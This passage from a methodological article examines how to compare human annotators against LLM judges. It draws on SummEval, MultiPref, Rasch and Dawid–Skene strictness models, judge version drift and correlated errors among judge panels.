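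Random error by the crowdworkers can't explain this. One crowdworker's scores correlate with the average of the other four at about 0.62, and Narayanan estimates the reliability of the five-person average at 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error. If the crowdworkers had measured the same thing as the experts, only with random errors of their own, the judge's expected correlation with the crowd on coherence would be 0.58, but the actual correlation is 0.03. The expected figure is the judge's correlation with the experts, divided by the square root of the experts' reliability (0.79) and multiplied by the square root of the crowd's (0.83).

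A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either, since the experts' own averages predict the crowd's no better than the judge does. Averaged over the four criteria, the correlation with the experts rises from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest (with a dip at 3 billion parameters), while the correlation with the crowd stays between 0.02 and 0.05.

Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers let an overall impression determine all four scores. This is partly supported by the crowdworkers' scores on different criteria, which correlate at 0.54, against 0.44 for the experts. But it doesn't fully explain their scores, because the crowd's overall impression should then at least resemble the experts', and the two correlate at only 0.07. Summary length doesn't explain the crowd's scores either, as its correlation with them is never above 0.09.

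### What the crowdworkers' scores measured

Narayanan then measured how much each panel's scores vary with the system and with the article, using η² (eta squared). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between group averages, where the summaries are grouped either by the 16 systems or by the 100 articles. Even random scores give a small η², because group averages differ by chance. For 16 groups the expected value is (16 − 1) / (1,600 − 1), or 0.009.

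| Scores | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's scores therefore contain no detectable information about which system writes better summaries, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared how individual SummEval annotators rank the systems on relevance and found that the experts agreed with one another far more than the crowdworkers did.

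Narayanan infers from the variation in the crowd's scores between articles that the crowdworkers responded to properties that all 16 summaries of an article share, but this can explain only a small part of their agreement. The article accounts for at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's averages, while a reliability of 0.83 means that the crowdworkers agree on about 83% of it. Most of their agreement must be about differences between summaries of the same article, and those differences have almost nothing to do with the system, the length, or the quality that the experts and the judge rated.

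A clerical error would produce this pattern. If the crowd's scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still differ between articles, but the scores would lose nearly all relation to the systems and to the experts' scores. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures within each panel, but those figures would stay the same if all five crowd scores for a summary had moved together. Although there is no direct evidence of such an error, it would be worth having a few new people rescore a sample of the summaries before theorizing about what crowdworkers value.

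Narayanan shows that the expert and crowd panels aren't interchangeable, but doesn't call the crowd wrong. The crowd annotators passed a screening and scored consistently, and the study doesn't establish which panel is right or how skilled the annotators are. The experts had a second round that the crowd did not, which may have made their scores easier for a judge to match. That round can't explain why the judge fails to match the crowd, because the experts' scores aren't used in that comparison.

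### The fluency rule

On fluency, it was arguably the experts who departed from the written rule. Under the definition, sentences should have no "formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences". SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, yet the experts gave nearly all the systems an average above 4.4 out of 5. The rule makes no exception for missing capitals, but the experts evidently ignored them, which was probably sensible.

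*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the median expert score on 320 of the summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, which is worse than chance. Haldar and colleagues think their prompt may have contributed, because it told the judges that summaries should have no formatting problems. If so, a researcher who treated the expert scores as correct would count the judges as wrong for following the prompt.

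Narayanan's fluency figures don't reveal this problem, partly because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If a panel lowered every score by one point, its correlation with the judge would not change. Correlation can therefore show that two panels rank the summaries differently, but not that one panel is stricter. Alpha does fall when the levels differ, and on fluency the crowd's alpha with the experts was also negative, at −0.39.

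### Experts and crowdworkers choosing between answers

Jha compared annotator pools on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. MultiPref has 10,461 such comparisons between the answers of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. In MT-Bench, the pools are the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts, so neither pool consists of crowdworkers.

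A pool of two people has no majority when they disagree, and MultiPref's two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha avoids breaking these ties by using only comparisons on which the members of each pool agreed with each other.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which both pools were unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
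| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

Jha describes the 9.2% as a floor because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier, but whether it is one depends on the denominator. It amounts to about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the full dataset, which is also the rate Jha gets by treating every split within a pool as a tie. Other ways of handling the splits raise the rate to as much as 29.8%. The 265 or so clear reversals are well supported, but any higher count depends on how one treats splits within a pool.

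### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Despite these reversals, both pools ranked the six models in the same order, on MultiPref and on MT-Bench. A ranking depends on each model's average win rate, so reversals can change it only if they repeatedly favour the same model. On MultiPref, switching from the experts' labels to the crowd's changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points.

The order stayed the same partly by luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, a pair that close has a 38% chance of swapping, and the chance falls to 5% only when the models are 4.3 points apart. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would have an 86% chance of at least one swap, and with twenty models a swap would be almost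 certain.

To support this calculation, Jha resampled the actual comparisons, and at least one of the six models changed rank in 28% of the samples. This matches the normal calculation for six evenly spaced models, but the actual gaps are uneven. If the closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change in the ranking can't be as low as 28%. With the actual gaps, the normal calculation gives at least 60%. The two methods therefore don't confirm each other, although the broader point holds, since a longer leaderboard has smaller gaps between neighbours.

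Fabbri and colleagues cite a similar contrast in a 2012 study by Owczarzak and others, where inconsistent annotation left the ranking of summarization systems intact but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable. But changing the annotators can change the system rankings too. SummEval's crowd scores barely differ between systems, and Narayanan cites a 2021 study of machine translation in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems quite differently.

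A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that annotators label consistently. It also doesn't help validate a judge, because the judge has to match the label on each item, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

### Judges that agreed with the crowd

Jha gave each of three judges 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing the two answers in both orders. The table covers the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

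| Judge | Comparisons | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three agreed more with the crowd. The main estimate, which Jha committed to in advance, uses all the comparisons and shows smaller gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, with two of the three intervals touching zero.

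The second judge also failed at first. With half as many comparisons, its gap was 3.2 points and the interval included zero. Jha then ran it on the full number and reported both results. Rerunning a failed test with more data makes a false alarm more likely, so the first result should still be taken into account.

Jha originally attributed the gap to label noise but later withdrew that explanation. As shown earlier, random annotator errors reduce the best judge's accuracy the most, so noisier expert labels should have produced the largest gap for the best judge. Instead, the first judge, which reversed its preference on 45% of comparisons when the answers were swapped, had the largest gap, and the third, which reversed on only 24%, had the smallest.

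The withdrawal may be premature. The three intervals overlap heavily, each judge's figures cover a different subset of comparisons, and the committed estimates (2.6, 4.3 and 2.2) don't follow the pattern. A judge that ignores the order of the answers also isn't necessarily more accurate. Since the experts disagreed with each other half the time, noise in their labels is still a reasonable candidate explanation. Jha mentions another explanation, that companies may have trained these models on preferences bought from crowdworkers, but nobody has tested it.

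As described earlier, the order of the answers and the output format had much larger effects than the choice of pool. When the format changed, one judge switched from answer A to answer B on 146 of 500 comparisons and from B to A on only 3. Having the pools label the same items only partly protects against this effect, because a format that pushes a judge toward B will raise its agreement with whichever pool chose B more often.

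### Why the two studies disagree

On SummEval, the judge agreed with the experts, while the crowd's scores had almost no correlation with either the judge's or the experts'. The gap in agreement between the two pools was much smaller on MultiPref, where the judges agreed moderately with both experts and crowd, and slightly more with the crowd.

One possible reason is that the two groups of experts differed in how much they agreed among themselves. SummEval's experts could see their colleagues' scores when revising their own, while MultiPref's experts disagreed on half the comparisons. When experts disagree on an item, a judge can't match all of them, which limits its accuracy.

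The two datasets also differ in their tasks and in who counts as an expert. SummEval's annotators applied four written criteria, and a judge can read the same definitions. Choosing the better of two answers, as annotators did in the other dataset, depends more on taste, and crowdworkers' taste may be closer to what the models learned in training. SummEval's experts had written about summarization, while the other dataset's experts had passed a screening for knowledge of a subject.

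The two studies used different judges, and neither varied these factors one at a time, so the evidence doesn't favour one reason over the others. Running the same judges on both datasets would be an easy first step. Scoring the judges against the SummEval experts' first-round scores would show how much the second round helped.

Other studies are inconclusive. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) found, across 20 datasets, that models' agreement with people depends on the people's expertise, as well as the task and the source of the text. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two judges agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 on three qualities of a reply. The lay raters' average agreed with the same experts' average at 0.41 to 0.53, on 60 double-coded items.

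Calderon and colleagues offer a formal test for this kind of comparison. They adapt it for projects with one expert and several non-experts, to check whether the model matches the expert more closely than the non-experts do. This version uses the expert as the standard, so it can't reveal that the expert is biased.

### Fourteen political science studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) avoids the unequal rounds of SummEval. It uses one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. Thirteen language models, 165 crowdworkers and three political science PhD students (the paper's authors) applied the same written rules. The students didn't discuss difficult cases or revise their labels together.

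Each crowdworker labelled 20 texts from one study. On those texts, average alpha with the three students was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd, a gap of 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23). The models agreed with the students more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 studies. The largest exception was a task about whether texts portray Western countries as dysfunctional, where the crowd's alpha was 0.43 and the models' was 0.22.

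This resembles SummEval in direction, but the gap is far smaller and the comparison uses only one small group of trained people. To check that group, Nakamura and colleagues had five specialists label the texts from two of the studies. On the texts where the models agreed most, the specialists' labels matched the models' 90% of the time and the crowd's 68% of the time. On the texts where the models disagreed most, the specialists' labels matched the models' 56% of the time and the crowd's 66% of the time.

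That reversal is partly a result of how the researchers selected the texts. If the models split almost evenly on a text, about half of them must disagree with any label, whoever supplied it. Their average agreement with the specialists therefore could not have been much above 50%. The crowd's agreement was not limited in this way, because the researchers had not selected the texts for disagreement among crowdworkers.

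Nakamura and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter. They rewrote the rules for a task about whether advisers discuss an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. When the three students relabelled the same 100 texts, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Separate groups of 10 and 12 crowdworkers used the old and new rules on the same 20 texts. The group with the new rules disagreed less among themselves. Their agreement with the students was 66%, compared with 60% for the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Vague rules can evidently cause a lot of disagreement, even on identical items.

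### Two annotators and five judges

The pattern in the invented example, where every judge scores worse against one annotator, has also occurred when annotators labelled the same items. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two annotators and five judges labelled the same 90 astronomy research questions. One annotator was a professional annotation team and the other was a non-expert. Each label recorded whether later papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or not addressed it.

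| Judge | Kappa with professional team | Kappa with non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Every judge's kappa is 0.16 to 0.20 higher with the professional team than with the non-expert. The non-expert marked 9 questions as not addressed and the team marked 24, so they may have required different amounts of evidence.

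The professional team's labels can't be treated as an answer key, though. The team's kappa with the non-expert was 0.17, about the same as its kappa with the judges, and on the 31 questions where the team felt surest, its kappa with GPT-4.1 was only 0.11. Mao blames the label scheme, which doesn't define when later research has "substantially" answered a question. On that view, the non-expert read an unclear rule more generously, which isn't bias in the sense used here. The five judges also agreed with one another far more than with either annotator, with kappas of up to 0.71, so they may simply share a reading of the rule that happens to be closer to the team's.

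### Annotators who differ in strictness but not in kappa

The check can also miss large differences between annotators on shared items. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied image generators that write a plan before they draw. Four annotators scored 168 of the images against a reference description of what each should show, giving 0 if the image didn't depict it, 1 if it partly did, and 2 if it clearly did. The automated judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model.

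The judge's kappas with the four annotators were 0.53, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.58, so no annotator stood out on this measure. But the annotators' average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26, a difference of more than a fifth of the scale.

The judge's own average explains part of this. Xu and colleagues had selected the images so that the judge's three scores were equally common, which puts its average at exactly 1.0, between the strictest annotator and the most lenient. The form of kappa they used also reacts weakly to strictness. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it equals

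2 × covariance / (judge's variance + annotator's variance + (difference in averages)²).

The judge's variance here is 0.67. If an annotator's labels vary equally, a difference in averages of 0.26 adds only 0.07 to a denominator of 1.33, which lowers kappa by about 5%, for instance from 0.58 to 0.55. Subtracting each annotator's average from the judge's would have shown the spread immediately, from +0.18 for the strictest annotator to −0.26 for the most lenient. This corresponds to the rate difference in the table described earlier.

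These figures also did not show that the judge itself was biased. Xu and colleagues first tested whether it favoured images made from particular kinds of plan and found no sign that it did, but with 21 images per kind the test could not have detected a bias below about 0.45 points. In a second round, two annotators labelled images for 40 new prompts, with four kinds of plan for each prompt. Comparing each annotator's labels within a prompt cancels that person's general strictness. The judge scored images made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning. The same difference was −0.05 in one annotator's labels and +0.10 in the other's, and Xu and colleagues dropped their claim that the short description was better.

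## Evidence from statistical models of annotator strictness

The four people who scored the generated images all scored the same ones, so simple averages were enough to show that they differed in strictness. When annotators label different items, a low average may come from a strict annotator or from poor items. Educational testing has the same problem, because different examiners mark different students' essays. Researchers in that field use models that estimate item quality and rater strictness together. These models can also include an automated judge as a rater. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that frameworks for automated scoring treat the scorer as one more rater and require its developers to demonstrate its agreement, strictness and fairness.

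### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to raters who score summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, such as fluency and relevance:

log(*P*(*m* + 1) / *P*(*m*)) = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δₖ − τₘ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater *r* gives item *i* a rating of *m* + 1 rather than *m* on dimension *k*. On the right, θᵢ is the item's quality, ρᵣ is the rater's strictness, and δₖ reflects how hard it is to score well on the dimension. The threshold τₘ reflects how hard it is to move up from *m* to *m* + 1, so a five-point scale has four thresholds.

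Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.0, the rater's strictness is 0.5, the dimension's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.3. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, so the rater is equally likely to give either score. A rater with a strictness of 1.5 would be 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4.

The equation depends only on differences, so the researcher has to choose a zero point. Cong and colleagues set the panel's average strictness to zero. A positive value therefore means that an annotator is stricter than the panel's average, but not necessarily stricter than the rules.

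For pass-or-fail labels on a single dimension, the model reduces to quality minus strictness (ρ), and we can estimate strictness by hand. When a judge and annotator A label the same answer, the probability that only the judge passes it, divided by the probability that only A passes it, is exp(ρ_A − ρ_judge), because the answer's quality cancels out. A's strictness relative to the judge is therefore roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of answers that only the judge passed to answers that only A passed.

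In the following invented example, A and B label different answers and the judge labels all of them.

| | A's 100 answers | B's 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the annotator | 70 | 50 |
| Passed by the judge | 80 | 50 |
| Passed by the judge alone | 15 | 10 |
| Passed by the annotator alone | 5 | 10 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Strictness relative to the judge | log(15/5) = 1.10 | log(10/10) = 0 |

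The model estimates that A is stricter than B by 1.10 log-odds, although the judge's accuracy is the same for both. If the judge had an even chance of passing an answer, A would pass it one time in four. B passed fewer answers than A, but the judge also passed far fewer of the answers B received, which suggests that they were worse.

The 95% interval for the difference between A and B runs from about −0.2 to 2.4, so A and B could be equally strict. With 1,000 answers each in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.5.

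### The Dawid–Skene model

An annotator who fails many good answers and passes equally many bad ones could have a Rasch strictness close to zero. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model describes this annotator better because it estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the annotator might give. With pass-or-fail labels, the table contains only the annotator's sensitivity, specificity and the corresponding error rates.

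Because the true labels are unknown, the usual fitting procedure alternates between estimating them and estimating how each rater labels items. It starts with provisional true labels, such as majority votes, and tabulates how often each rater gives each label to items of each true class. It then uses these tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for each item. It updates the tables with these probabilities and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize.

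Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use tables of this kind for two simulated people who compare pairs of answers, called first and second here:

| True verdict | Expert chooses first / tie / second | Novice chooses first / tie / second |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 90% / 5% / 5% | 50% / 25% / 25% |
| Tie | 10% / 80% / 10% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| Second is better | 10% / 5% / 85% | 25% / 25% / 50% |

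Suppose the expert chooses the first answer and the novice the second. In the simulation, each answer is better in 40% of pairs, and the other 20% are ties. The weight for "first is better" is 0.4 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.090. The weights for a tie and for "second is better" are 0.006 and 0.020. Dividing 0.090 by the sum of the three weights gives a 78% probability that the first answer is better, so the expert's label counts for much more than the novice's.

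Multiplying the entries assumes conditional independence, as in Hui and Walter's method. The basic model also assumes that a rater has the same error rates on easy and hard items.

### Linking annotators who share no items

A Rasch model can compare two annotators, A and B, only if shared items connect them, directly or through other raters. If nothing connects them, we could add 1 to B's strictness and 1 to the quality of every item B labelled without changing any predicted rating. The labels therefore don't show which of them is stricter.

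*Subset connectedness*, a Winsteps help page for the Rasch program Facets, gives an example with four students in two unconnected groups. Facets estimates student 1 at 0.09 and student 2, from the same group, at −2.25, and this gap of 2.34 is meaningful. It estimates student 11, from the other group, at −0.45, but the gap of 0.54 between students 1 and 11 is arbitrary.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, only the judges connect the three pairs of annotators, and some of the connections are very weak. A Rasch estimate of strictness depends on the disagreements, and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with A3 on only two responses. The estimate also requires disagreements in both directions, because the formula above would divide by zero if the judge had passed every answer that A passed.

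Without a connecting rater, the researcher has to make an assumption. One is that the annotators are equally strict, but this rules out the very differences the researcher wants to measure. *Judging Plans and Facets* points out that anyone who compares raw scores already makes this assumption. If the researcher assigned items at random, it is more reasonable to assume that the annotators' items are equally good on average. Raters may also depart from the assignment plan. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that raters who were meant to change partners may never do so, and recommends analysing the first ratings as soon as they arrive.

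Researchers disagree about how much overlap is enough. Linacre, in *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, describes a linked plan that uses 8% of the ratings in the full design, but with low precision. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a study of medical examiners, reports guidance that 7% can be enough but finds little empirical support for it. In one simulation it cites, three shared performances per examiner gave almost the same estimates as eight, but in another study, estimates became less consistent as the overlap shrank. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, also stresses that accuracy depends heavily on the number of shared raters and tasks.

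An automated judge avoids most of this difficulty because it can easily rate every item. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Aramaki (2024) tried something similar with two groups of essays that had no writers or raters in common. They trained a scoring model on the first group's essays and the writers' estimated abilities, then used its predictions for the second group to put both groups on one scale. This was about as accurate as linking the groups through a few writers whom both sets of raters had marked.

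The drawback is that each annotator's strictness is now measured relative to the judge. If the judge becomes 1 unit stricter between A's items and B's, B will appear 1 unit more lenient relative to A than B really is, and we could not detect the error from B's labels.

Comparing annotators against a steady judge also doesn't show which of them follows the rules. In the earlier example where two explanations fitted the same counts, A's strictness relative to the judge is log(110/70), or 0.45, and B's is −0.45. A is stricter than B in both explanations, so the model estimates that difference correctly but can't show which explanation is right.

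### How much a judge's standard shifts

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much judges' strictness varies, using hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored every essay at least three times.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations barely reflected this difference in strictness.

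The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models. A positive number means that the newer one is more lenient.

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were statistically significant at the 1% level after correction for testing five pairs. Sunkavalli reached the models through a single hosting service, so a shift could come from the model or from the way the service ran it. Either would distort a comparison of annotators. If a researcher scored A's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and B's with Sonnet 4.6, B would look more lenient by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. The two trained people who marked each set of English essays differed by no more than 1% of the scale on average,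 so a change of judge could easily hide the difference between annotators.

Rescoring a fixed set of essays can catch these shifts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% probability, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Sunkavalli also calibrated each version against 100 human-scored essays. On average, this removed the false 133-point drop, though a single calibration would typically still be off by 6 or 7 points.

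A judge's standard can also vary between items, even when the judge's version stays the same. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. On the first two sets, an annotator who received mostly strong essays would look too lenient.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found similar variation in ratings of hate speech. They used a Rasch model of 11,143 people's answers to ten questions about social media comments to set a scale. They then placed nine language models on that scale, using 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. All nine were more likely than the median person to rate a comment as hateful.

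The models' tendency to rate a comment as hateful depended on which group the comment was about. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of nine models and 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. Every model was more likely than its own average to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. If one of these models were used as the common reference for comparing two annotators, the one who received more comments about Muslims would appear more reluctant to call comments hateful than they really were.

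Changing the prompt can also shift a model's standard. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four models became significantly less likely to give the more hateful rating, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

### Raters who don't measure the same thing

Both models assume that the raters are trying to measure the same quality. SummEval is a hard test of this assumption, because its experts' and crowdworkers' average scores are almost uncorrelated. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to all eight of SummEval's human raters and another to 17 language models. The model of the human raters appeared to fit well overall, because the scaled differences between actual and predicted ratings had a standard deviation of 1.015, close to the ideal of 1.

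The estimated quality of the summaries was still a mixture of two nearly unrelated opinions. Its rank correlation with the quality estimated from the language models was only 0.37, rising to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues used only the three experts and the seven largest language models. Good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that raters share a standard, and an annotator's strictness relative to such a mixture is hard to interpret.

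Adjusting for strictness also left some disagreement that varied by dimension. The language models' ratings were hardest to predict on consistency, while human ratings were hardest on coherence. An annotator who mostly rated consistency might therefore agree less with the judges for reasons that a single strictness value can't account for.

Zhang and colleagues turned SummEval's scores into 1,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. This cancels any general strictness, because a strict rater marks down both summaries. The remaining errors are those each rater makes when choosing between the two.

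*BayesJudge* was fitted to the human labels alone, then again with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts included. Each fit's error tables were then tested by predicting each person's labels from the other people's, without using the judge's verdicts. The tables from human labels alone predicted experts' labels correctly 44% of the time and crowdworkers' 69% of the time. With the tables fitted alongside the judge, accuracy was 67% for experts and 43% for crowdworkers. The five crowdworkers had outvoted the three experts until the judge sided with the experts. Adding a judge can therefore change which annotators look reliable, even when the human labels stay the same.

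Zhang and colleagues seem to overinterpret the tables when they conclude that crowdworkers tend to call a tie when in doubt. The crowdworkers chose a tie in 13.9% of comparisons, slightly less often than the experts (15.9%).

### Recovering planted errors

No real dataset includes a known table of each annotator's errors, so Zhang and colleagues also tested *BayesJudge* on synthetic data. The simulated expert and novice from the table above labelled 1,000 comparisons, and so did two simulated judges. One of the judges favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers fitted the model to the first 800 comparisons without using the true verdicts.

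The model recovered both tables well. The reported errors, 0.065 for the expert and 0.054 for the novice, combine all nine cells of a table and amount to about 2 percentage points per cell. Comparing 800 labels with the true verdicts would be about as accurate. In another run, Zhang and colleagues added a person who always chose the first candidate, and the model identified that habit without getting worse at estimating the expert's errors.

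The estimate was less accurate for the biased judge. The planted preference for the answer shown first had a strength of 2.0, and the estimate of 1.40 was in the right direction but 30% too small.

The test of human bias is also narrower than it seems. Zhang and colleagues describe the novice as choosing the first answer too often, but the novice's table treats the first and second answers identically, so recovering that table shows that the model can measure carelessness. Only the person who always chose the same candidate had a strong one-sided bias, which is an extreme case. A more useful test would introduce a moderate bias, such as an annotator who marks one good answer in five as a failure.

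Recovery from synthetic data shows that the equations and code work when the data follow the model's assumptions. This test is useful because a method that fails it is unlikely to work on real labels, but it doesn't show that real annotators meet the assumptions. The simulation draws each rater's errors independently and keeps their error rates the same for all items, and most of its comparisons have a clear winner. It therefore can't show what happens when a judge and an annotator tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers could examine this by adding a shared error, such as a habit of failing short answers, and measuring how far the estimates move.

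The starting assumptions also affect the error. *BayesJudge* normally starts by assuming that raters are usually right. When Zhang and colleagues started it from the opposite assumption, the error in the expert's table rose to as much as 0.20.

### What the models add to a table of accuracies

In the worked example, the judge's accuracy was 80% against both annotators, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The difference in pass rates, recommended earlier, would have done so, because the judge's pass rate was 10 percentage points higher than A's and equal to B's.

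But the rate difference also depends on how clear the cases are. An annotator with a strictness of 1.10 relative to the judge passes 25% of answers that the judge has a 50% chance of passing, a difference of 25 points. On answers that the judge has a 95% chance of passing, the same annotator passes 86%, a difference of only 9 points. A strict annotator who receives obvious cases will look nearly normal in the table. The Rasch model adjusts for how clear the cases are. The regression of agreement described earlier can also adjust for difficulty, but it predicts only whether two raters agree, so it doesn't estimate the direction of a bias.

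Both models can give an interval for each estimate, including the estimated difference between two annotators who never labelled the same item. These intervals don't allow for shared errors or a shifting judge, so they are too narrow if either is present.

The models add much less when every annotator has rated every item. Sunkavalli's judges all scored the same Portuguese essays, and two ways of fitting the Rasch model ranked the judges by strictness in the same order as their average scores did. The model is most useful when items are divided among annotators, but that is also when it depends most on the judge that links the annotators.

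The basic Rasch model also assumes that all annotators are equally consistent, so a careless annotator can distort its estimates. Uto and Aramaki describe an extended version that estimates each annotator's consistency as well as strictness. This version needs more labels because it has more parameters to estimate.

With several judges, a researcher can test the link between annotators by fitting the model separately for each judge, with that judge as the only connection. If A comes out about 1.1 stricter than B every time, a shift in one judge's standard is an unlikely explanation. If the estimates differ by more than chance, at least one judge's standard shifted between A's items and B's. Agreement between judges from the same family is weaker evidence.

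## Whether the annotator or the judges are wrong

The check's strongest possible result is that every judge does worse against the same annotator. In the invented example, all three judges scored six to eight points lower against B, and in Mao's study of astronomy questions, all five judges agreed less with the non-expert than with the professional team. If the annotators labelled the same items and the gap is too large for chance, they do label differently. But the more often the judges make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the annotator is wrong.

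### How often judges are wrong together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine language models from seven companies as judges of 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong when it differed from the most common label. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

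Kohli summarises this dependence as an effective number of judges. Each judge gets a list with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The average correlation between two judges' lists, *r*, was 0.391. If a single judge's entries have variance *v*, the average over *k* judges has variance

(*v* / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

while the average over *n* independent judges would have variance *v* / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

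*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

For the nine judges, *n* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because *n* levels off at 1/*r*, about 2.6. Groups of five judges already averaged 1.96.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagreed about. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons between two answers with a fixed correct choice, it was 1.99.

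Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also used RewardBench. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They then compared several panels on the same 400 comparisons:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
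|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Both groups of stronger models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| The six stronger models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

Choosing judges from different companies evidently doesn't make them independent. The three models from different companies had the most correlated errors in the table and were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair also came from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60).

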